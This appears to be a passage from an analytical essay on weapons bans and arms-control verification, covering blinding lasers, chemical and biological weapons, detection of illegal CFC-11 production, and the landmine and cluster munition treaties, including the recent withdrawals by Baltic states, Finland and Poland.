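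When a weapon had military value, states that expected to lead in it were reluctant to ban it, but states that expected to fall behind were keen to. Britain opposed a ban on expanding bullets, which it had, but supported a ban on bombers because it feared them.

### Borrowed outrage

Campaigners for a pre-emptive ban have no victims to point to. When the 1899 conference discussed poison gas shells, the American delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody could yet say whether they were inhumane, because nobody had developed them. Supporters of early bans therefore have to appeal to people's outrage at older weapons. The political scientist Richard Price calls this "grafting", or attaching a new rule to one that people already accept.

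The ICRC deliberately compared blinding lasers to poison gas. In September 1994 it published a short brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Supporters of the ban also pointed out that many countries still executed criminals, but none still blinded them as a punishment. Thirteen countries had backed a laser ban when government experts met in August 1994, and by January 1995 there were 25. The increase came before the Norinco advertisement and the Human Rights Watch report, so the ICRC's campaign may deserve some of the credit, though governments had also had more time to consider the question. The brochure did not change the American position, which shifted only after real products had appeared and Congress had intervened.

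Comparing a new weapon to something the public already condemns works only if the comparison is believable. Soldiers blinded by gas were a good precedent for soldiers blinded by lasers because the injury was the same. Such a comparison would be harder to make for a weapon whose harm is unfamiliar or spread thinly across many people.

### Judging early bans by what follows

Defenders of early regulation argue for judging it both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what later lawmakers built on it. On this view, the balloon declaration was less of a failure than it appears. The 1907 conference extended the ban on attacking undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", which included aircraft. Jurists drafted rules of air warfare in 1923, and although no state ratified them, the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1977 governments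 agreed on detailed treaty rules for attacks from the air. This argument extends Percy and Sandholtz's claim that norms rarely die.

Almost any failed rule will look useful if it gets credit for every later law on the same subject. The bombing of many cities before 1977 may have done more to produce that year's new rules than a declaration about balloons had. There is better evidence that the early rules affected how governments justified their attacks. When France first bombed German factories on a large scale in 1915, it defended the attack by saying that the factories made poison gas, but civilians still died in later raids.

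Protocol IV has done well on the first test and only moderately on the second. In December 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court voted to make the use of blinding lasers a war crime, for states that accept the amendment. But the 1995 conference also left several matters for later, including production, stockpiling, compliance and the definition of blindness, and the protocol's text has not changed since. At the 2022 seminar Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that fear of reopening the negotiations had made it hard for the CCW to discuss how the protocol was working. Advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as a precedent, but their opponents dispute that it is one.

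### Did states give up anything they wanted?

Sceptics say the laser ban succeeded because it prohibited something armies did not want. Lodal's remark about military requirements supports this view, as does the fact that American forces took two types of prototype laser weapon to the 1991 Gulf War and used neither. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, concedes that blinding lasers would not have been "a groundbreaking addition to warfare". The ban also let armies keep every laser they relied on.

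The American record doesn't entirely fit this account. By 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all written requirements for small laser weapons. Army lawyers had concluded that causing blindness did not make a laser weapon illegal, and about a dozen laser weapon projects were active in 1995. The Pentagon went further than the protocol required when it cancelled the rifle laser. The weapon was officially meant for use against optical equipment, so the United States could have argued that the protocol allowed it. The Pentagon gave up little by cancelling it, since the whole programme was worth about a thousandth of one year's defence budget.

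The weapon's value also depended on who else had it. An army would have gained something from being the only one with blinding lasers, but once cheap copies reached its enemies, it would have had to treat large numbers of its own blinded soldiers. Dazzlers also made blinding lasers easier to give up because they could stop a person from aiming without permanent injury, much as new refrigerants made it easier for manufacturers to give up CFCs. The ban took effect before any army had built units or training around blinding lasers, and before any large industry depended on selling them.

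The balloon declaration also dealt with a weapon of little use at the time, and it lapsed as soon as that changed. It expired after five years, so governments had to decide whether to renew it just as aircraft were becoming promising. Protocol IV, by contrast, has no expiry date, so a party that wanted blinding lasers would have to withdraw openly or violate it. That makes it harder for governments to change their minds but does not prevent it. The mine ban has no expiry date either, and five of its members left when they felt threatened by Russia.

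The laser ban has not yet faced a comparable test, even though armies want lasers much more than they did in 1995. In August 2026 the US military shot down three Mexican cartel drones with a laser (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). A few days later the US Navy's top officer ordered the Navy to equip sailors with high-energy lasers as soon as possible (Ceder, 2026, *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights*). In May, Russian forces had swept blue dazzler beams at a Ukrainian drone attacking a warship in Novorossiysk. The drone hit its target anyway, probably because it was steering by a thermal camera, which visible light does not affect. Most of this new demand is for weapons that burn drones or overload their cameras, so it has put little pressure on the ban on blinding people.

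## Seeing a breach: telling forbidden use from permitted use

Negotiators left a production ban out of the 1995 laser protocol after four governments argued that it would need inspections. Verification, or checking that other states keep to an agreement, is hardest for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, or both permitted and forbidden ones. A factory that makes laser range-finders could also make lasers that blind. Inspectors could tell which kind it was making, but they would also learn other things about the factory, and governments often mind that more than the ban itself.

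### The transparency–security trade-off

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that cut back together could save money and keep the same balance of power, but states seldom do this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a transparency–security trade-off. A state could prove that it isn't secretly cheating by letting its rival inspect, but inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

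Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the watched state keeps to a deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) · S ≥ λG − k

- λ (lambda) is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds.
- τ (tau) is the chance that the rival detects a round that has not succeeded.
- S is the most that the deal can be worth to the watched state, which loses it if the rival finds out.
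- G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than after its rival had caught and punished it.
- k is the cost of a round of arming.

A rival can discover cheating either by detecting the secret weapons programme or by seeing the finished weapon. Suppose the programme costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 60, and the penalty for being discovered is 10. Cheating then has an expected gain of 5 before any penalty, and the rival needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting the programme to deter it. If the weapon is worth 100, the rival needs an 89 per cent chance.

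More access raises τ, but it also raises what the rival could gain by using its new knowledge to attack or out-arm the state it inspects. Suppose the watched state can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance of detection. The two states can then limit the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one, although both would gain from limiting either. If satellites and spies already give the rival the chance of detection it needs, neither state has to admit inspectors and the trade-off does not arise.

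Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft between the world wars. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so France insisted on inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British guarantee against Germany, and the discovery would have made that guarantee worth less.

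The powers could instead have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and spies could probably have verified compliance. But the ban would have damaged their economies far too much. A broad ban is often easier to verify than a narrow one, because any example of the technology is a breach, but states give up more by accepting one.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a harsher case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign of guilt. Washington was also backing attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his security. Citing captured recordings in which Iraqi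 officials worried about the regime's safety, Coe and Vaynman reject many analysts' earlier view that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran.

The trade-off between detecting breaches and protecting secrets can ease. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating on medium-range missiles, the Americans demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own secret plants. The 1987 treaty required much less. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

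Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always object that inspectors might spy. Coe and Vaynman answer this with internal government papers, which are better evidence than speeches, but they chose their three rivalries for variety, not at random. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role in her explanation. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarizes her 2026 book, in which she argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make arms control possible. The missile treaty fits that account too, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985.

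### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces this to two properties. One is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, are developed separately and are deployed differently, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. A warship, by contrast, has guns and armour that cargo ships don't need. Inspectors must look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

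Integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, determines how much inspectors learn by accident. It depends on the technology's cost and range of uses. Inspectors visiting a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory may expose commercial secrets and the weak points of many other military systems.

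Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Five of these changed enough to count twice, which makes 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Prediction | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects | 2: satellites to 1970, long-range rockets since 1970 | Treaties on both |
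| Hard to distinguish, widespread | Almost no agreements | 5: satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 | One treaty, on biological weapons, without inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Narrow rules or intrusive inspections | 6: nuclear, chemical, biotechnology to 1953, rockets to 1970, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, none on the other three |
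| Easy to distinguish, widespread | Agreements with few or restricted inspections | 16, including warships, aircraft, artillery, explosives and lasers | Limits on thirteen; the other three say little, because victors imposed the limits on defeated states |

The nuclear case shows how states can cope when forbidden and permitted uses look alike. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons therefore leaves enrichment legal and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check where the material goes. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its reactors, but it accepted inspections because they would also show Moscow that it was not building a bomb. Proposals to monitor the computing power behind AI systems partly copy the treaty's approach.

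States mostly avoided inspections for widespread technologies whose forbidden uses were easy to tell from permitted ones. For eight of these, including lasers, they relied on their own intelligence services. Where they did need inspectors, such as to count tanks and combat aircraft in Europe under a 1990 treaty, they restricted when and where the inspectors could go. The mine ban depends mainly on members' reports about themselves, with fact-finding visits available if others suspect a breach.

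Another solution is to forbid an act that outsiders can see. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned using chemical and biological weapons in war but not making them. Victims and enemies notice when an army uses gas, but outsiders might not notice when a chemical plant changes what it makes. Under such a rule, however, other states learn of a breach only after the damage is done.

### Satellites before and after 1970

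Telling what a satellite was for went from easy to hard within about a decade. In the 1960s each satellite did one job. Spy satellites typically flew over the poles, so that the Earth's rotation brought new territory into view, while most American scientific flights left from a different launch site. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet satellite's purpose from public information. The superpowers had signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and has no provision for inspections. American officials trusted their own intelligence to detect a violation, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had doubts.

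In the 1970s satellites began to serve both soldiers and civilians, and spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but could not say how the Soviets might verify that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban might expose sensitive military information and harm civilian uses of space.

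Other scholars blame the collapse of superpower relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. However, the talks had stalled before then, and the same governments had signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles that June. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is more convincing, but the comparison with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is still uneven. That treaty banned something neither side much wanted, because missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply than satellites could. A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have protected the satellites both armies had come to depend on, but it would also have taken away a useful way for each to attack the other's.

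### How the coding could mislead

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet the study classes chemicals as having few uses and biotechnology as widespread, because military concerns weighed more in the chemical talks and commercial concerns in the biological ones. That is a reasonable reading of the history, but it bases the classification partly on the negotiations that the classification is meant to explain. If chemicals were classed as widespread, one of the most intrusive inspection systems ever agreed would be in the group where the theory expects almost no agreements.

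The study also counts many kinds of limits as agreements, including caps on numbers and terms that victors imposed, so it is better evidence about when states can agree on any limit than about when they can agree on a ban. Only two episodes test the most favourable combination, and both involve the same two superpowers. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles had no agreements, which Vaynman and Volpe treat as neutral because governments had other reasons not to want one. A stricter reader could count these cases against the theory. On the other hand, the study leaves out components such as semiconductors, which governments have had little reason to limit. Including them would have added easy support for the theory, because they are in use everywhere and their forbidden and permitted uses are hard to tell apart.

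Vaynman's two studies explain one important case differently. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1972 the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the rockets themselves, because space launchers had grown larger and still used well-known open pads, while missiles had moved into underground silos. American intelligence stressed these physical differences in a 1971 estimate. The explanations are compatible, since a satellite photograph helps only if the objects in it look different, but the data set assigns the whole change to the technology.

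### Chemical and biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union would have rejected one as too intrusive. The United States had already given up its own programme, saw little military value in the weapons and assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat. An attempt to add inspections failed in the early 2000s. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States rejected the proposed system because it might reveal companies' proprietary information.

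The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) power to inspect military sites and civilian factories in its 193 member states. The negotiators balanced inspection against secrecy through "managed access", which lets inspectors enter any site but allows their hosts to lock away documents and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped to write the procedures. They were already subject to government inspections and had fewer new secrets to lose than biotechnology firms did. The older stigma against gas also made governments more willing to accept inspections.

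The worst violator of each convention was not caught in time. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector could go and check. Defectors exposed the programme about a decade later.

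Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and OPCW staff verified the destruction of the stocks Syria declared. But Syrian forces used sarin and chlorine afterwards, so the declaration had been incomplete or production had resumed. The convention lets members demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of a suspect site, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

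Inspections still made a difference. OPCW investigators could collect and publish evidence, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights, whereas the biological convention had no body that could have established what happened at Sverdlovsk. But inspectors seldom discovered hidden programmes first. Wasil and colleagues note that an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which the IAEA confirmed violations. Iraq's concealment of its biological weapons came to light after Saddam's son-in-law defected. This record leaves out programmes that nobody betrayed, so we cannot tell from it how often cheating succeeds.

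### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

In the case of CFCs, scientists found a breach without entering the country responsible. CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, has no natural source, mixes through the whole atmosphere and lasts for about 50 years. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration measures the gas at stations around the world, and scientists can work out emissions from the measurements:

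emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount in the air ÷ lifetime

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11. If the gas has a lifetime of 50 years, natural processes destroy 2 per cent, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the amount falls by only 40,000 tonnes, someone must have emitted 60,000. If in a later year it falls by 27,000, emissions have risen to 73,000, even though the air holds less CFC-11 than before.

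The decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere slowed from about 2013. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. They concluded that the increase did not come from past production, such as gas leaking from old refrigerators and foam, and that someone was probably making new CFC-11. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist outside the team, called it "rogue production" in a report by the Associated Press (2018). *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* examines how much old stocks could still release.

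Global averages could not show where the gas came from. Stations on the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from mainland China. Researchers used weather models to trace the air and found the main source in eastern China, chiefly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also got Chinese foam makers to admit that they used the gas. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes about 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Much of the rest of the world has few monitoring stations, and nobody has firmly located the source of the remaining increase.

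Measurements of other gases supported this finding. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and some of the carbon tetrachloride escapes. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* found signs of a new source of the gas in Shandong after 2012.

Chinese officials inspected foam factories and closed illegal workshops. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China had dropped sharply. Publicity and pressure were enough, without the other parties restricting trade with China, probably because the producers were small firms evading Chinese law and the government had little reason to protect them. A government hiding its own weapons programme would have had much more reason to resist.

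Sampling air from outside a country exposes none of its other secrets, so the transparency–security trade-off did not arise. The breadth of the CFC ban also helped, because the protocol forbids nearly all production and new CFC-11 in the air was therefore suspicious in itself. But about five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. EFCTC, an industry body for fluorocarbon producers, calculated that the extra emissions added only about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer could tolerate such a delay, but a state that learned of a rival's new weapon five years late might already have lost its advantage.

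The method also cannot distinguish legal sources from illegal ones. The protocol lets factories make CFCs and carbon tetrachloride as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that almost none escapes. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* and related work try to estimate emissions from these permitted sources so that scientists can identify any that remain unexplained, but this is still difficult. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples and found that eastern China was still emitting some 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. The study identified chemical and machinery manufacturing as possible sources, but emissions from those industries could come from leaks during permitted work or from a breach.

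## Stigma and campaigns: landmines, cluster munitions and poison gas

Governments let inspectors into chemical factories in the 1990s partly because poison gas already carried a stigma. Campaigners set out to attach the same stigma to anti-personnel mines and later to cluster munitions, although armies had relied on both for decades. Most governments agreed to ban both weapons. Since 2024 several countries that fear a Russian attack have left the treaties.

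### How gas became shameful

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about 1 per cent of the military dead. About 2 per cent of American gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter of the Americans hit by other weapons. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price therefore argued that cruelty alone cannot explain why governments outlawed gas and kept high explosive. Gas was also useful enough that every major army on the Western Front adopted it, and by the Second World War Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked.

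Price attributes much of the stigma against poison gas to historical accident. In 1899 the Hague peace conference banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. No army had such shells, so the promise was easy to make, but it set gas apart from other weapons and linked it to the ancient prohibition on poison. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and its defenders pointed out that the declaration covered only projectiles. Britain used chlorine five months later. The rule stopped neither country, but governments felt obliged to excuse their use of gas, which they never did for explosive shells.

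Public fear of gas grew in the 1920s as American chemical manufacturers, who wanted tariffs, and the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which wanted money, warned that gas dropped from aircraft could wipe out cities. According to Price, these exaggerated warnings backfired by strengthening support for a ban. In 1925 governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol against using gas in war, though many reserved the right to retaliate. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and Japan used gas in China. Price notes that both chose opponents they regarded as less civilised.

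No army used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gassing Germany and called moral objections absurd. They advised against it on military grounds, and he gave way.

Fear of retaliation explains the Pacific war less well. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, but American forces did not use gas on the islands they were invading. That March, American bombers burned much of Tokyo, killing about 100,000 people. American leaders were willing to kill civilians, so the stigma on gas probably had some effect. But they also had few gas munitions in the region and worried that Japan would gas the Chinese.

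### Which weapons attract a campaign

Many weapons cause terrible injuries without attracting a campaign. To find out why, the political scientist Charli Carpenter mapped the links between the websites of organisations that work to protect civilians, surveyed and interviewed their staff, and ran focus groups with senior officials. She found that a few organisations were central and that smaller groups tended to follow their lead. On weapons, the most important were the ICRC and Human Rights Watch.

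In a 2011 article, Carpenter examined two causes that these organisations had largely ignored. One was depleted uranium, a dense and mildly radioactive metal used in armour-piercing shells. Activists had formed a coalition against it in 2003, but scientists disputed the evidence that it harmed civilians. The other was autonomous weapons, which had no known victims. Carpenter argued that the lack of victims could not fully explain the neglect, because the ICRC had campaigned against blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

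Her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes* followed campaigns on autonomous weapons, on compensation for civilians harmed by lawful attacks, and against circumcising baby boys. Officials in the focus groups said they considered how severe the harm was and whether a campaign could win. When discussing particular proposals, they also talked a good deal about relations within the network, such as which other groups were involved and whether the cause would clash with existing work. The circumcision campaign, for example, risked complicating campaigns against female genital mutilation.

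Robotics experts had called for a ban on autonomous weapons for several years with little response from the big organisations. Human Rights Watch took up the cause in 2012, and an international campaign began the following year. Over this period, the weapons and the main arguments changed much less than the attention they received.

But central organisations prefer causes they expect to win, so the campaigns they support may succeed partly for other reasons. Carpenter's work is better at explaining which weapons reach negotiations than which governments accept a ban.

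### Landmines and the move out of the CCW

The 1949 Geneva Conventions dealt with who should clear mines but did not ban them, as Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* recounts. The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines restricted how armies could use them, but only in wars between states. In Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, government forces and rebels scattered mines across farmland, where they remained after the fighting moved on. According to the *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), mines killed or injured about 24,000 people a year in the late 1980s, mostly civilians.

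Surgeons and aid workers saw landmine injuries at first hand. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and several groups that treated victims or cleared mines, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. By 1997 more than 1,000 groups had joined.

Price studied this campaign too and identified four techniques. Campaigners publicised the injuries, built a network across countries and professions, and grafted the new ban onto the old rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a mine cannot do. They also shifted the burden of proof by demanding that governments justify keeping mines, an ordinary weapon that armies had rarely needed to defend. In 1996 the ICRC published a study in which military experts examined 26 conflicts and found none where anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome.

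The CCW could not agree on a ban, because it worked by consensus and several major powers wanted to keep their mines. Its review conference deadlocked in Vienna in 1995, then resumed the following year and adopted tighter restrictions. In October 1996 Canada invited about 50 sympathetic governments to Ottawa. At the end of the meeting Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

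Austria drafted a text, and Norway, Belgium, Germany and South Africa also helped drive the talks. These middle powers changed the rules that had given opponents a veto. To take part fully in the final negotiations in Oslo, a government had to endorse the aim of a total ban. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide. In Oslo, the United States asked for an exemption for Korea, a nine-year delay and an easier right to withdraw. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997 and opened it for signature on 3 December, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation.

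### Cluster munitions in 2008

Campaigners and middle powers used the same method against cluster munitions, whose small bomblets often fail to explode and then act like mines. In the last days of its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired cluster munitions that left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets in the south. That November the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Governments adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

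The negotiators made concessions so that American allies would join. The treaty allows members to fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions, and its definition leaves out certain weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, each able to detect and attack a single target. Britain, France and Germany joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, as they had with mines, and so did Israel, India and Pakistan.

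The middle powers could write strong landmine and cluster munition treaties quickly because they did not need the consent of states that valued the weapons. For the same reason, neither treaty restricts the armies most likely to use these weapons in a large war. Supporters hoped stigma would influence those armies anyway.

### Did the stigma reach states outside the treaties?

More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor now lists twelve producers, all outside the treaty. Egypt and Israel have stopped production without joining. Trade fell even further. From the mid-1990s until 2024, governments hardly ever exported the mines openly, whether or not they belonged to the treaty. About a dozen governments were laying mines in the late 1990s, but around 2010 monitors could confirm new use only by Myanmar's government.

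The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty had also influenced American policy. The United States last used mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, stopped exporting them in 1992, and under President Obama limited their use to Korea. But the export ban came before the treaty, and the stigma has been too weak to keep policy the same from one president to the next. President Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022 but agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

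Casualty numbers are less useful evidence, because people still step on mines laid decades ago. The ICRC says casualties have dropped by over 75 per cent from their late-1990s peak and credits the treaty, under which members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But several of the wars in which armies and rebels laid the most mines also ended in the 1990s and early 2000s.

Casualties have risen recently. According to the Associated Press (2026), monitors recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this the highest total since 2020 and links it to new use, production and acquisition. Myanmar (1,891 casualties) and Syria (1,602), both outside the treaty, accounted for about half of the total. Much of Syria's increase came from civilians returning home after the Assad government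 fell, not from new mines.

Non-members gave up mines most readily when they were at peace or had little use for them. Russia, by contrast, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. The pattern is similar for cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania abandons cluster munition ban* (2024) reports that a German television investigation found some of these weapons had passed through Germany, a party to the ban. MAG (2026) reports that the latest annual count of cluster munition casualties rose by almost 240 per cent.

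### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave either treaty and, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, the first to withdraw from any humanitarian arms control treaty. Its parliament voted 103 to 1, with three abstentions, to quit the cluster munitions convention (Perminas 2024, *Lithuania leaves convention banning cluster munitions*). Five countries then left the mine ban. The dates below come from the UN Secretary-General, who receives and publishes withdrawal notices as the depositary of both treaties.

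| Country | Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Mine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Mine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Mine ban | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine ban | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine ban | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

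SIPRI's summary gives the Finnish and Polish dates the wrong way round.

Lithuania had never owned cluster munitions. In its withdrawal notice, which the UN published as *Lithuania* (2024), it explained that it had signed the ban early in the hope that the rest of the region would follow. Theories of diffusion describe this kind of imitation, but Russia, the neighbour that mattered most, stayed out and used the weapons widely in Ukraine.

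In their notices on mines, the states give military reasons. Latvia had finished destroying its stockpile in 2010 but now considered mines irreplaceable as part of a wider defence (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Poland warned that enemies could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Finland wanted to prepare for long, large-scale warfare (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025).

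These governments have started to act on their decisions. Poland plans to produce anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War and may export some to Ukraine, according to *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026). Finland, which joined the treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines, is now seeking a million, according to an October report linked in *Global landmine casualties hit a five-year high, driven by Myanmar, Syria* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

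The withdrawals drew criticism but no penalty. ICBL-CMC's *12 MSP to the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of the states at a September 2024 meeting on cluster munitions voiced concern about Lithuania's plan to withdraw. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reports that at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against leaving the mine ban.

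Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because if a member of the mine ban is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. Ukraine's president signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). But the notice that reached the UN on 18 July, published as *Ukraine* (2025), instead announced a suspension from 17 July and gave no reasons. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) interprets the suspension as an attempt to restore reciprocity with Russia, which never accepted the ban. The other parties rejected the suspension, so Ukraine is still bound by the ban.

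### Bans under threat of invasion

A state that gives up a weapon needs a reason to stay in the ban when an enemy keeps using it. Russia has not joined the mine ban, so members have no promise of restraint from it. Lithuania pointed out in its withdrawal notice that Ukraine's membership had not kept out Russian mines. Russia does belong to the laser protocol, so that ban offers its members more assurance. When war seemed unlikely, Russia's neighbours risked little by renouncing mines. The invasion of Ukraine increased the risk, and stigma was not strong enough to outweigh it.

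The ICRC objects that such treaties exist for wartime and that a changed security situation does not reduce the suffering mines cause. The governments that left the treaty reply that deterring an invasion also protects civilians. The strength of their case depends largely on how useful anti-personnel mines are, which the war in Ukraine has not settled. Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, but they also contained large numbers of anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows.

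The rule against leaving in wartime may also have encouraged early exits. A government that expected to need mines had a strong incentive to leave in peacetime, because if it waited until it was attacked, it would be in Ukraine's position, still bound and unable to use mines lawfully. None of the five countries gave this reason in its notice.

The five governments kept some limits on mines. In its notice on mines, Lithuania promised to fence and record minefields and to follow the CCW's mine protocol, the weaker agreement that campaigners had rejected in 1996 (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). This somewhat supports Percy and Sandholtz's view that states modify norms more often than they end them.

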